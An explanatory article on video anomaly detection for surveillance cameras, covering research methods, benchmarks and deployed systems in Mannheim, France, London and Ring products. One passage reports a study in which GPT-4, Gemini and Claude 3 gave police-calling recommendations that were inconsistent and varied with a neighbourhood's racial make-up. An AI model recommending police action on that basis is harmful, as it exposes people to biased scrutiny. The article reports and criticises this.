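Fraunhofer IOSB is also trying to do without collected examples. In its *Fraunhofer at IAA MOBILITY 2025* (2025), the researcher Manuel Martin says that generative AI lets users of the institute's AktiMeter system define situations flexibly, without gathering training data. The system monitors vehicle interiors, which are much more predictable than a city square. The institute was still working out how reliable it was.

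### One label for a whole clip

Sultani and colleagues labelled whole videos as normal or anomalous, which reduces the work needed to use existing footage. According to figures from Zhu and colleagues, a UCF-Crime video averages 7,247 frames, so one label covers about five minutes of footage at ordinary video speed.

Labelling whole videos gives many frames the wrong label. If a robbery takes up 500 frames of an average-length video labelled "anomalous", more than 90% of the video's frames are uneventful. Sultani and colleagues dealt with this by training on the highest-scoring segments. Zhu and colleagues describe another approach, in which Zhong and colleagues treat the labels on uneventful frames as errors. One network estimates which labels are wrong and corrects them, and a classifier then trains on the corrected labels. This raised the AUROC on UCF-Crime by almost seven percentage points.

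Weak labels therefore save annotators a lot of time, and the time needed for annotation was a serious problem in Mannheim. But somebody still has to record a robbery and recognise it as one, so weak labels do little about the rarity of incidents or the bias in which recordings people save.

### Learning from operators' verdicts

When an operator accepts or dismisses an alert, they also label a clip from the camera the detector is watching. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for using such verdicts. It notes that some outliers don't interest the expert, while some anomalies of interest are not outliers.

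Their method adjusts a rarity detector made of many simple parts. Each part looks at the data along one random combination of features and gives an event a higher score the lower its density there. The total score is a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = \sum_m w_m\, z_m(x)$$

where $z_m(x)$ is the score from part $m$ and $w_m$ is its weight. The method then works in a loop:

1. All parts start with equal weights.
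2. The software shows the expert the highest-scoring event that the expert has not yet judged.
3. The expert labels it as an anomaly of interest or as normal.
4. The software recalculates the weights and ranks all the events again.
5. The loop continues until the expert has judged an agreed number of events.

In simplified form, the fourth step chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{C}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\max(0,\,c - s(x_i)) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N}\max(0,\,s(x_i) - c) + \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

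$A$ contains the events the expert confirmed, $N$ those the expert rejected, and $c$ is the score needed to rank near the top. The first term penalises confirmed anomalies that score below $c$, and the constant $C$ gives these anomalies extra importance. The second term penalises rejected events that score above $c$. The last term keeps the weights close to the equal weights $w_0$, so that a few verdicts do not change the ranking too much.

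The table applies the idea to the university walkway, using invented scores and only two parts, one for unusual shapes and one for unusual movement. Both weights start at 0.5. Suppose they change to 0.3 for shape and 0.7 for movement after the guard rejects the wheelchair alert.

| Event | Shape | Movement | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
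| Car driven onto the walkway | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Assault | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pickpocket | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One verdict moves the assault to the top. It also lowers the score of the potentially dangerous car, because these two parts give it the same score as a wheelchair. The pickpocket scores 0.5 with any weights that add up to one.

Das and colleagues tested the method on standard tables of data, not on video. They counted how many true anomalies the expert found within a fixed number of verdicts, and their method was consistently among the best they compared. The method is a practical improvement for an operator who already receives too many alerts about wheelchairs, and it requires no prior collection of threats.

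Its main limit is that it learns only from events that already rank near the top. The guard never judges the pickpocket, so the software gets no feedback about missing that theft. New weights can bring a different kind of outlier to the guard's attention, as they did with the assault, but they cannot help with harm that every part of the software scores as ordinary.

The ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg in 2023 that Mannheim's software also learns from alarms that officers confirm. Judging by the Hamburg figures, officers would reject most alarms, with about a hundred harmless clips for every relevant one. The harmless clips could train the software to ignore dangling legs. They are less useful for hugs, because lowering the score of everything that looks like a hug also lowers the score of a strangling that looks like one. Marx added that people tend to trust a machine's judgement,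 so some of the confirmations may be wrong.

Officers in Mannheim were still watching the ordinary monitors, so they could have labelled all the crimes they noticed, including those the software missed. By 2025, the project was also testing a "black monitor", which stays dark until the software detects something. If officers eventually rely on that monitor alone, they will no longer notice what the software misses.

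Checking random footage instead would be very slow. Only about one minute in 166,000 shows a suspected crime, so an officer would have to watch about 2,800 hours to find a single example. It would be quicker to start from emergency calls and victims' reports, find the matching footage before the police delete it, and label it even if the software had raised no alarm. This would miss unreported crimes, but it would give the software examples of harm that it had scored as normal.

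## Do models follow a written definition of what to flag?

Some researchers propose that camera operators write down what counts as anomalous, and that software able to link images with text flag whatever fits. Because an engineer can describe a bag theft without having footage of one, this would avoid most of the filming and labelling that slowed the Mannheim project. It would also let each site choose between the two definitions of an anomaly, for example by listing thefts but not wheelchairs. But the approach works only if changing the text changes the alerts, and in several systems that accept a written definition, the alerts barely change.

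### A label that depends on the video and the text

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, formulate the idea for their system, LaGoVAD. They assume that the video $v$ and the definition $z$ together determine the label $y$:

$$y = F(v, z)$$

Changing the definition can change a video's label. A hospital may want alerts about people without masks during a flu outbreak but not at other times. Running is normal in most places but not in a library. A pedestrian on a road counts as normal in datasets about crime, but a motorway operator would want to know about it.

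A detector that receives only the video has to average over everyone's definitions. The best it can learn is the share of definitions under which the video is anomalous:

$$P(y = 1 \mid v) = \sum_{z:\,F(v,z)=1} P(z \mid v)$$

Suppose one customer in ten runs a library and only libraries object to running. The detector learns a probability of 0.1 that a clip of someone running should be flagged. If libraries later make up six customers in ten, that probability is wrong, even though people run as they did before. Researchers call this change concept drift. A detector that also receives each customer's definition avoids the problem, because the correct answer for any one customer is still yes or no.

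A written description of what to flag suits the threat definition better than the rarity definition. A guard can write "someone climbs over the counter", and software can compare a clip with that description. To apply "anything this camera rarely records", the software would also need the camera's history.

The assumption can also fail for threats. If the definition is "theft", the UCF-Crime footage of a person taking a T-shirt could have either label because it doesn't show whether that person works in the shop. Rewriting the definition would not supply that information.

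### How LaGoVAD uses the text

LaGoVAD scores a video in three steps:

1. CLIP, a pair of networks already trained to match images with captions, turns the frames and the written definition into lists of numbers that can be compared.
2. A further network combines the two, so that the text can influence the features of each frame.
3. The system calculates one anomaly score from the combined features and another from the video alone. It adds them together, using a weight that it learned in training.

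The third step lets the network do well without using the text. If most training videos are clearly normal or clearly anomalous, the score from the video alone will usually be right.

Liu and colleagues collected 35,279 training videos, about a third of them anomalous, in a dataset called PreVAD. Annotators gave each anomalous video a category, and a vision-language model then wrote a sentence describing the event. Training uses either the category names or these sentences as the definition, and treats a video as normal if it is paired with a description that does not belong to it.

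LaGoVAD did better than competing models on seven datasets it wasn't trained on. Removing the influence of the text lowered its average detection score from 76.4% to 73.8%, so the text seems to help. But each of those datasets has one fixed definition, so the tests don't show whether the scores change when the definition does.

Liu and colleagues therefore added a test called Drift@5, which counts only some of a dataset's anomaly types as anomalous and repeats this with five different selections. Frames of the selected types are positives, and all other frames are negatives, including anomalies of the unselected types. LaGoVAD's average AUROC was about 86% on both XD-Violence and MSAD, which looks like good evidence that the model follows the definition.

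### Why a blind detector can pass

Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, show that Drift@5 mostly measures something else. They call it definition following when a detector gives higher scores to the events that the current text describes, and definition blindness when it fails to do so. In the clearest case of blindness, the score depends only on the video:

$$S(v, z) = a(v) \quad \text{for every } z$$

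A blind detector can pass Drift@5 because most of the negatives are ordinary footage. Normal frames make up 96.4% of the negatives on UCF-Crime, 87.9% on XD-Violence and 88.5% on MSAD. Since AUROC is an average over pairs of frames, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \omega\,A_{\text{normal}} + (1 - \omega)\,A_{\text{excluded}}$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of negatives that are normal, $A_{\text{normal}}$ is the AUROC against normal frames, and $A_{\text{excluded}}$ is the AUROC against anomalies that the definition leaves out. If 88% of the negatives are normal, a detector that scores 90% against normal frames and 50%, or chance, against excluded anomalies gets $0.88 \times 90 + 0.12 \times 50 = 85.2\%$ overall.

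Song and Lee checked this with the part of LaGoVAD that never receives the definition. On XD-Violence its Drift@5 score was 84.7%, compared with 85.9% for the full system. On MSAD the gap was only 0.6 points. They then calculated the AUROC against excluded anomalies separately:

| Detector | Negatives | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | All (Drift@5) | 79.7% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
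| LaGoVAD | Excluded anomalies only | 49.9% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| VadCLIP | All (Drift@5) | 78.2% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| VadCLIP | Excluded anomalies only | 58.9% | 73.4% | 57.5% |
| DeCoS | All (Drift@5) | 78.5% | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| DeCoS | Excluded anomalies only | 64.6% | 88.1% | 62.3% |

DeCoS is Song and Lee's own method. On MSAD it has the same Drift@5 score as LaGoVAD, although it is almost 13 points better at separating the anomalies the user asked for from the others. At this task, LaGoVAD is close to chance on all three datasets. If an operator asked it to flag explosions, a shooting would be about as likely to get a high score as an explosion.

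LaGoVAD does use the text to name the type of event in a video. This separate output was right for 78% of XD-Violence videos. So the network can match videos with words, but the match has almost no effect on the score that would set off an alert.

This matters when the unrequested events are harmless. A detector that learned from its training labels to flag people falling over will keep flagging them at a skating rink, even if the manager's written definition excludes falls. Some operators would not mind much if the unrequested events were dangerous, since few guards would complain about an alert for a shooting, even if they had not asked for one.

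### Swapping the definition

A more direct test keeps the footage the same and changes only the definition. Song and Lee measured how well each detector separated a type of anomaly from normal frames, first with the matching definition and then with definitions of other types. The difference between the two AUROCs is the gain from having the right definition, and it is zero for a detector that ignores the definition.

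They also built clips that contain two different anomalies, and checked whether the definition of one anomaly made that anomaly stand out. Finally, they repeated this on 43 XD-Violence videos that naturally contain two or more kinds of anomaly. The table gives the results for XD-Violence in AUROC points.

| Detector | Gain against normal frames | Gain in spliced clips | Gain in natural videos |
|---|---|---|---|
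| LaGoVAD | −0.1 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| VadCLIP | 5.0 | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 20.9 | 36.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 17.7 | 27.1 | −6.1 |
| DeCoS | 49.2 | 53.5 | 36.1 |

The general vision-language models InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL follow definitions fairly well in the spliced clips but not at all in the natural videos, possibly because the two halves of a spliced clip come from unrelated videos, so the surroundings help to tell the events apart. In a real riot, the fighting and the shooting may happen in the same street within seconds of each other. The natural test is small, though, and the result for DeCoS varied by 8.6 points between training runs.

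The general models in this comparison are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models may follow definitions much better.

### Scoring definitions against one another

DeCoS, short for Definition-Contrastive Scoring, starts from the observation that a dramatic frame resembles many descriptions of anomalies at once. A picture of an explosion is closer to "shooting" than a picture of an empty street is. The method removes what the descriptions have in common:

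1. For each frame, CLIP measures how much closer the picture is to each definition than to a description of normal activity.
2. The software subtracts the average over all the definitions, which leaves the relative match $M_c$ for definition $c$.
3. A small trained network looks at how the frames change over time and adds a correction $r_c$, which also averages zero over the definitions.
4. The software multiplies the total by $g$, the anomaly score from the part of LaGoVAD that never receives a definition.

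The final score is

$$S_c = g\,(M_c + \rho\, r_c)$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed weight of 0.45. Suppose a frame of an explosion is closer than normal to "shooting" by 0.10, to "explosion" by 0.16 and to "riot" by 0.04. The average is 0.10, so the relative matches are 0, 0.06 and −0.06. All three descriptions fitted better than "normal" did, but only "explosion" still has a positive score. Because the scores for the different definitions always add up to zero, a frame cannot score highly for all of them merely by being dramatic.

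DeCoS doesn't rely on familiar event names. When Song and Lee replaced the names with plain descriptions, it separated each type of event from the other anomalies with an AUROC of 72.0% on UCF-Crime, 86.3% on XD-Violence and 71.8% on MSAD. When the user supplied a single definition, which DeCoS compared with normal activity, the AUROC was between 69% and 80%. DeCoS took 34 milliseconds to process a video that took the general models between 9 and 36 seconds.

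DeCoS's main weakness is the factor $g$, which comes from an older detector with a fixed definition of an anomaly. Suppose a hospital wants to flag people without masks. The detector treats them as normal and gives them a $g$ of 0.05, so even a strong relative match of 0.30 produces a score of only 0.015. A car crash outside the window, with a $g$ of 0.9 and a match of just 0.02, scores 0.018 and ranks higher. DeCoS should therefore be better at choosing among events the detector already treats as anomalous than at adding new ones.

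The tests can't show how serious this is, because all the definitions describe events that the datasets already label as anomalous. Song and Lee acknowledge that their results do not show that the method works for arbitrary definitions.

Some of their descriptions also show how hard it is to put a harm into words. One describes "stealing" as a person taking belongings that are not theirs, but a camera doesn't record who owns a bag. Another describes it as someone leaving a shop quickly with goods and bypassing the checkout. Software can look for that, but it would also flag an employee carrying stock and miss a thief who pays for one item and hides another.

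### Definitions that somebody might actually write

Some of the researchers who designed Drift@5 later objected in *ESOM* that its definitions are unnatural because they require a detector to treat explosions or car accidents as normal. The events that real users disagree about are usually minor, such as smoking or jaywalking.

Their replacement, OpenDef-Bench, has 770 surveillance videos totalling 27.7 hours. Some come from existing datasets, including ShanghaiTech and NWPU Campus, and others are new recordings. Annotators first marked every event that might be abnormal under some definition. They then wrote several plausible lists of anomalies for each scene. For a meeting room, for example, some lists included pets and others did not.

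Each of the 1,492 samples pairs a video with a list. In the samples that contain a match, the list has between 3 and 20 entries, and exactly one fits the event. The other samples have no matching entry. Some entries are deliberately similar, such as riding a bicycle with one hand and cycling with a passenger.

The detector's first task is to find when the event happens, and AUROC measures how well it does this. The second is to pick the right entry from the list or answer that nothing on the list occurs.

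| System | Drift@5 on XD-Violence (AUROC) | Finding the event in OpenDef-Bench (AUROC) | Picking the right entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 85.7% | 48.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, whole video at once | 78.8% | 54.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, short windows | 81.7% | 52.7% | 27.4% |
| ESOM | 89.3% | 59.2% | 32.7% |

ESOM, the team's new system, uses the same Qwen model with additions but is still wrong about two-thirds of the time on the second task.

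These scores are very low, but poor definition following may not be the only reason. LaGoVAD's AUROC is 45.7% on ShanghaiTech, where the definition never changes, so it seems to struggle with small, undramatic events on a campus. A person smoking in the distance is also hard to make out. To separate failures to recognise an event from failures to follow the definition, researchers could report how often a model describes the event correctly without being asked whether it is anomalous.

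A result from ESOM suggests that models rely too much on category names. Before the system examines any footage, a language model rewrites the user's text as a table that states what belongs in each category, which similar cases do not, and when an event starts and ends. It also replaces the category names with letters, so the system has to use the written description rather than whatever it associates with a word like "abuse". On UCF-Crime, this replacement raised the event classification score from 37.5% to 41.3%.

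### Comparing a hazard with what it resembles

A definition can also state what should not count. A guard who wants alerts about fights might add "but not judo practice". The harmless look-alikes that Yin and colleagues pair with their eight hazards serve this purpose. Four of the pairs are:

| Hazard | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|
| Assault or fight | Contact sport, martial arts training, dancing, stage performance |
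| Person collapsed or injured | Resting, exercising, stretching, sleeping |
| Burglary or theft | Shopping, deliveries, maintenance, moving boxes |
| Trespassing or unsafe climbing | Authorised workers, guards or residents |

An alternative wording for the first pair adds play-acting and rehearsal.

Suppose a clip of judo practice scores 0.24 as a match for "fight", 0.15 for ordinary activity and 0.27 for "martial arts training". If the system compared the "fight" score only with the score for ordinary activity, the margin would be 0.09. Comparing it with the higher of the two harmless scores gives a margin of −0.03. A vision-language model then makes the final decision from these margins and the frames.

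The full system reached an AUROC of 86.2% on UCF-Crime, compared with 80.6% when Yin and colleagues questioned the same model directly. On UBnormal, the AUROC rose from 70.4% to 77.6%. It is not clear how much the look-alikes contributed, because none of the reported variants removes only them. One variant kept the look-alikes but gave the model the raw margins, without enlarging them when there were signs of a hazard. Its AUROC on UCF-Crime was 80.9%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than with direct questioning.

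UCF-Crime is also a poor test of the idea. Its annotators rejected pranks when they collected the videos, so it probably contains few staged fights. A better test would mix real assaults with judo classes and rehearsals filmed by similar cameras.

For the first two pairs in the table, the footage often includes something that distinguishes the two explanations, such as a referee or a yoga mat. The other two pairs depend on permission, which the footage rarely shows. Listing both explanations makes the uncertainty explicit but does not resolve it.

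The exact wording matters a little too. Yin and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of every description, and the AUROC on UCF-Crime fell to 84.7% with one set and 85.2% with the other. These losses are small, but an operator with no labelled footage cannot find out which wording works best.

### Why "yes" is a poor anomaly score

The simplest way to use a written definition is to ask a vision-language model whether a clip fits it, yes or no. Song and Lee, who studied how to turn such answers into scores, found that this discards much of what the model has computed. Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible reply. If "yes" has a probability of 0.56 for one clip and 0.94 for another, the model answers "yes" to both, and the clips get the same score even though the model estimates that the second is much more likely to be an anomaly.

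With only two possible scores, many pairs of frames are tied, and each tie earns half credit in the AUROC. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

where TPR is the share of anomalous frames that get a "yes" and FPR is the share of normal frames that do. A model that answers "yes" to half of the anomalous frames and 5% of the normal ones gets 72.5%, however well its probabilities rank the frames within each group.

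On UCF-Crime, four models averaged 72.2% when Song and Lee used the models' answers for scoring and 85.3% when they used the probabilities. The prompts, frames and models were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring.

Asking for a rating instead of a yes or no helped less than expected. On a scale from 0.0 to 9.0, the models used only about 13 of the 91 possible values, and the AUROC was 79.7%. Taking a majority vote over several yes-or-no answers did not help. Averaging many sampled answers did help, because the share of "yes" answers approaches the underlying probability of a "yes".

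This result also affects the comparison of definition following, in which Song and Lee asked the general models for a single number between 0.00 and 1.00 and used the number itself as the score. Given the findings of their other paper, this method probably understates how well those models can follow a definition. It is less likely to explain the negative results in natural videos, because tied scores pull a difference towards zero, not below it.

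Using probabilities improves the ranking, but the video prompt still joins five descriptions, from "anomalous" to "dangerous", in one question. A probability of 0.9 could mean that the clip is almost certainly unusual or that it is almost certainly violent, and a guard would respond very differently to the two. Five separate questions would give five probabilities, and an operator could then decide how much weight to give each.

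### Whose idea of a threat applies by default?

If the written definition has little effect, or if nobody writes one, the software uses whatever standard it learned in training. LaGoVAD's standard comes from the PreVAD dataset, whose seven broad categories include violence, robbery and fire, but also "daily accident". One of the narrower types is "sport fail", and some of the anomalous videos come from online collections of people's mishaps.

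Liu and colleagues selected videos partly by having a language model read a description of each one and judge whether it contained an anomaly. They instructed the model to answer "abnormal" if ethical guidelines prevented it from giving an analysis. Human annotators later categorised the anomalous videos and removed unsuitable ones, which may have corrected some mistakes. Even so, an operator who installs the system has no obvious way to find out that its examples of an anomaly included a fall from a skateboard.

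Written lists can also contain questionable standards. *SmartHome Bench* (2025), a test for home cameras, includes forced entry and suspicious loitering in its list of abnormal security events. Suspicious loitering covers people who loiter and people "wearing unusual attire that deviates from the norm". Unusual clothing is merely rare, but the list presents it as a threat. A model that followed this definition perfectly would flag a visitor for wearing unusual clothes.

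An early study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), tested what general models do when left to judge for themselves. The researchers showed videos from Amazon Ring home cameras to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked whether a crime was happening in each and whether the model would recommend calling the police. According to Techopedia, there were 928 videos, from a collection that Calacci built in 2020. Human annotators recorded the type of activity, the time of day, and the gender and skin tone of the person on camera. The researchers also used census data to describe the neighbourhood.

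About 39% of the videos showed a crime, but the models nearly always answered that there was none or gave an ambiguous reply. Their recommendations on calling the police also did not match whether a video showed a crime. A model might recommend calling the police over a video with no crime, and Penn State reports that a model might flag one vehicle break-in but not a similar-looking one. The recommendations also varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

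Some of these answers are more consistent than they sound, because the two questions are different. A sensible person might call the police about someone trying door handles before any crime has taken place. The developers may also have trained their models to avoid accusing people of crimes, which could explain the answers to the first question without revealing much about how the models judge threats. Neither point explains why the models gave different recommendations for similar break-ins, or why the neighbourhood made a difference.

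The cause is hard to establish because, according to MIT News, the researchers had no access to the models' training data or inner workings. Jain suggested that the models might have learned only "arbitrary patterns or noise" where people assume they have learned norms. The effect of neighbourhood suggests that at least part of the pattern was not random.

All three models are several generations old, so these results do not show how current ones behave. It would be useful to repeat the test by giving current models the same clips twice, once with the question alone and once with a written policy on when to call the police. If the make-up of the neighbourhood still predicted the recommendations in the second run, the models would be applying a standard that is not in the policy.

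## What do camera systems in use treat as worth an alert?

Anyone who installs a camera system adopts some definition of an anomaly, even if they never write it down. Some suppliers have derived the definition from the footage. The French government set a list of events by decree. London's transport authority had software that could not detect a particular harm, so it used a detectable movement as a substitute.

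### AISight

BRS Labs, a company in Texas, applied the rarity definition almost unchanged. Its software, AISight, learned what was normal in each camera's view and sent guards an alert when something departed from it. Nobody at the site had to list threats or write rules, so the alerts depended on what people usually did in front of each camera. A promotional article, Security Magazine's *Abnormal Behavior and Adaptive Learning* (2008), presents this as an advantage over software that looks for pre-programmed behaviours, because programmers have to update that software whenever a new threat appears.

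According to Security Systems News' *BRS Labs awarded patent 2m deal*, the bid documents from San Francisco's transport agency required a system that would "autonomously learn" the activity on its cameras and send clips of unusual behaviour. But the examples in the press sounded like threats. asmag mentioned an unauthorised person on the tracks and a package left on a bench, and Slate's *U.S. Cities Embrace Software To Automatically Detect "Suspicious" Behavior* (2012) mentioned unusual loitering and activity in restricted areas. AISight would flag these events only where they were rare. Security Magazine assumes that unusual events are likely to be threats when it says guards can focus on events with "the highest probability of being threats".

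BRS Labs explained in Mass Transit's *Coming to a Transit Agency near You* that if people start using a previously unused door often, AISight learns the new pattern and quickly stops sending alerts about it. This definition works well if staff have found a shortcut, but AISight would also stop sending alerts about trespassers who have found a broken lock once their trespassing became routine.

Route Fifty's *AI surveillance cameras can learn, remember ... and forget* (2012) reports that the company told customers AISight also "forgets" activity that becomes less frequent, so that it can raise alerts about that activity again. If staff stopped using the door over the summer, the first person through it in September might set off an alert, though the door would be no more dangerous.

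These are the company's accounts of how the software should behave, not measurements from a station. The product is also defunct. *Lazy Venturebeat Reporting Touts BRS Labs For AI* (Honovich, 2017) calls BRS Labs "long dead".

### Ring's unusual-event alerts

On 6 January 2026, Ring (2026), Amazon's home-camera company, announced AI Unusual Event Alert, a beta (experimental) feature that uses the same definition. According to Ring's help page *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, the software compares each event with the camera's recent motion patterns and the type of activity, and notifies the owner only of events that "deviate from recent patterns". Events are therefore judged against the household's routine, although Ring decides how recent the patterns must be and how large a deviation counts.

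The feature relies on another one, in which a vision-language model writes a description of the first few seconds of each recording. The owner can also read why the system marked an event as unusual. This is more useful than a score alone, because an owner who reads that the alert was about a visitor at an odd hour can judge whether the hour matters.

The feature is meant to reduce notifications, so the main risk is that it withholds one the owner would have wanted. Suppose couriers come to a house every afternoon, and a thief walks up the path at the usual delivery time to take a parcel. The first few seconds would look like another delivery, so the owner might get no alert. A friend arriving with a large bunch of balloons would be more likely to trigger one. The camera still saves both recordings, so the owner could find the theft later.

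Those are predictions from the definition, not reported incidents. Separately, Ring says its descriptions can be wrong in poor light or when several activities overlap. A wrong description could lead the system to mistake a routine visit for a new event, or the reverse.

### France's list of eight events

France took the choice away from both the footage and the supplier. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse surveillance footage in real time at large sporting and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics, and a decree of 28 August 2023 fixed what the software could look for. The French Sénat lists the eight events:

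- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the usual direction of travel
- a person or vehicle entering a forbidden zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- the start of a fire

An event on this list warrants an alert however often it occurs. Unlike AISight, the software did not learn while in use, so it could not start classifying frequent intrusions as normal.

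The government's decree named the events to detect, but operators still had to decide what would trigger an alert, as the Comité d’évaluation's official report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), shows. For excessive density, they often required more than ten people at over five per square metre. During the Olympics, the RATP, which runs the Paris metro, set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that the software raised no alerts of that kind.

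### Geometry and interpretation

The software did best on events that an operator can define by drawing on the picture. It detects an intrusion by finding a person and checking whether they are inside a marked zone, and it detects someone going the wrong way by comparing their movement with an arrow. The Comité d’évaluation judged the results for intrusion, direction and density broadly satisfactory.

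The software made some errors because a camera flattens the scene. In the picture, the head and chest of a person standing safely on a platform can overlap the track. The software also mistook passengers getting on and off trains for intruders.

Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. A typical rule might raise an alert when nobody has been near a suitcase for a minute, but the owner may be just outside the picture. If a stranger stands beside an abandoned bag, the software may treat the stranger as the owner. The software also flagged benches, bins and puddles and, more seriously, people sitting still, including homeless people.

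At the SNCF, the national railway, only 21 of 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics were relevant. Another 168 were errors, and the remaining 81 were correct detections of cleaning equipment, which is left unattended for good reason. To sort such detections, the SNCF had to write a second definition, under which an opaque bag was worth checking but a broom or an open bucket was not.

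The Comité d’évaluation calls alerts like these 81 "operational" false positives, because the software did what its settings required but the operator had no use for the result. In a "technical" false positive, the software misreads the picture, for example by taking a bench for a suitcase. Both kinds matter in the RATP's figures for the Olympics:

| Event | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant to operations |
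|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| Excessive density | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |

Density alerts were the most accurate but the least useful, with one relevant alert in 346. Of the 1,569 technically correct alerts, staff passed only 14 to the security control room. The RATP says few alerts added anything because so many security teams were already in the stations. Some of the alerts that staff didn't pass on may therefore still have shown something dangerous, and more of them might have been useful on an ordinary night.

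The results for falls and fires were very poor, and the need to interpret behaviour explains only some of the failures. The software could not reliably distinguish people who had fallen from people who had lain down on purpose, which can require judging intent. Other errors were failures to recognise what was in the image. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. It also reported headlights, illuminated signs and the reflection of a low sun in fountains as fires.

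Weapon detection, which only Cannes tested, had both problems. During the film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could trigger an alert. Later in the year, with better-placed cameras, the software correctly detected soldiers' rifles and toy pistols. It also flagged a sword at the Christmas market, and police officers went to check, but the sword was a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

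The software's clearest successes were in detecting intrusions into marked zones. At the Gare du Nord, it alerted the SNCF's video operators to a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area. The operators told security staff, and police later arrested the person. All three interventions that the SNCF credited to the software during the Olympics concerned intrusions.

None of these figures measures how many events the software missed. To find that out, people would have had to watch the same footage, or stage intrusions and abandoned bags. The operators rarely did either, although the Comité d’évaluation had asked for such checks.

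### The French scheme in 2026

The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament first extended it to 2027, and Article 50 of a new security law, RIPOST, now extends it to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

The law also now lets authorities use the software when there is no match or concert, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Each authorisation can last three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, expects this to make the software's use almost permanent in some places.

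Longer use could improve the results, since most of the operators' progress during the experiment came from adjusting settings and camera positions. But it would not solve the problem of a bag's owner being outside the camera's view.

### Raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested camera software at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes how staff narrowed 77 possible uses for the software to 11 groups. They first consulted specialists and station workers, so the people who would receive the alerts had a say in what triggered them.

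They wanted alerts about aggression, but the team lacked the training data, as Mannheim's police did. The team used raised arms as a proxy event instead, because TfL considered this "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". How well a proxy works depends on the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{arms raised} \mid \text{aggression})}{P(\text{arms raised} \mid \text{no aggression})}$$

TfL's reason covers only how people behave when they fight or surrender. They may often raise their arms then, but they also do it to wave, stretch or put on a coat. A rarity detector estimates how common a behaviour is, but not how often people do it when there is danger.

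The trigger produced 66 alerts, some of which may have come from staff acting out the behaviour in tests. No workplace violence was reported at the station during the trial, so none of the alerts led staff to a reported attack on a colleague, although passengers may have fought one another. The trial therefore could not show whether the software would have detected an attack. Nor do its results settle whether the proxy was "good enough", as O'Malley describes it in *Test tube* while acknowledging that people sometimes set it off simply by raising their arms.

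Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach their radio could also raise their arms to alert a supervisor. This use is easier to justify because the gesture is an agreed signal, so the software does not have to infer aggression from it. A supervisor would still need to notice the alert, and passengers would still set it off by accident.

The software also sent an alert when someone sat on a bench for more than ten minutes, loitered in certain areas or stayed beyond the platform's yellow line for more than 30 seconds. The team based some of these time limits on behaviour before earlier suicide attempts on the network, which gives those proxies at least some basis in harmful cases. But long waits on a bench are common too, and the bench trigger alone produced 1,953 alerts.

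### What staff did with the alerts

Some alerts were accurate but not worth having. The software detected litter very well, but its frequent alerts about newspapers and paper cups annoyed staff so much that the team switched them off. It also correctly sent an alert every time a train driver walked through a gate at the end of one platform, so the team stopped using alerts for that gate.

The fare-evasion trigger sent an alert when two people passed through a gate together. During school travel hours, many of these pairs were parents with children. The team marked such alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. The software had correctly detected what the trigger described, so this change corrected the trigger's definition of fare evasion.

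Supervisors could mark an alert "Invalid", "Valid (Action Required)" or "Valid (No Action Required)". The last label covers the same cases as the French report's operational false positives, such as a member of staff in a restricted area. When these cases are recorded separately from invalid alerts, engineers can tell whether to improve the software or change the trigger.

The software at Willesden Green also alerted staff to wheelchairs, which both definitions of an anomaly handle badly. The station has no step-free access to its platforms, so the 59 wheelchair alerts were meant to let staff offer help, whether or not wheelchairs were rare or dangerous there.

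### Products that claim to judge threats

Some companies now say their software assesses the threat itself. In Lasky's *Security Will Be Agentic* (2026), Vikesh Khanna of the security company Ambient.ai describes a move from generating alerts to "contextual reasoning" and "threat assessment". Ring launched Active Warnings alongside its unusual-event alerts. According to EFTM's *Ring are bringing new AI features to their cameras including Fire Watch* (2026), the feature plays a warning message if the camera detects an intruder and the software judges from their location and actions that they are a threat.

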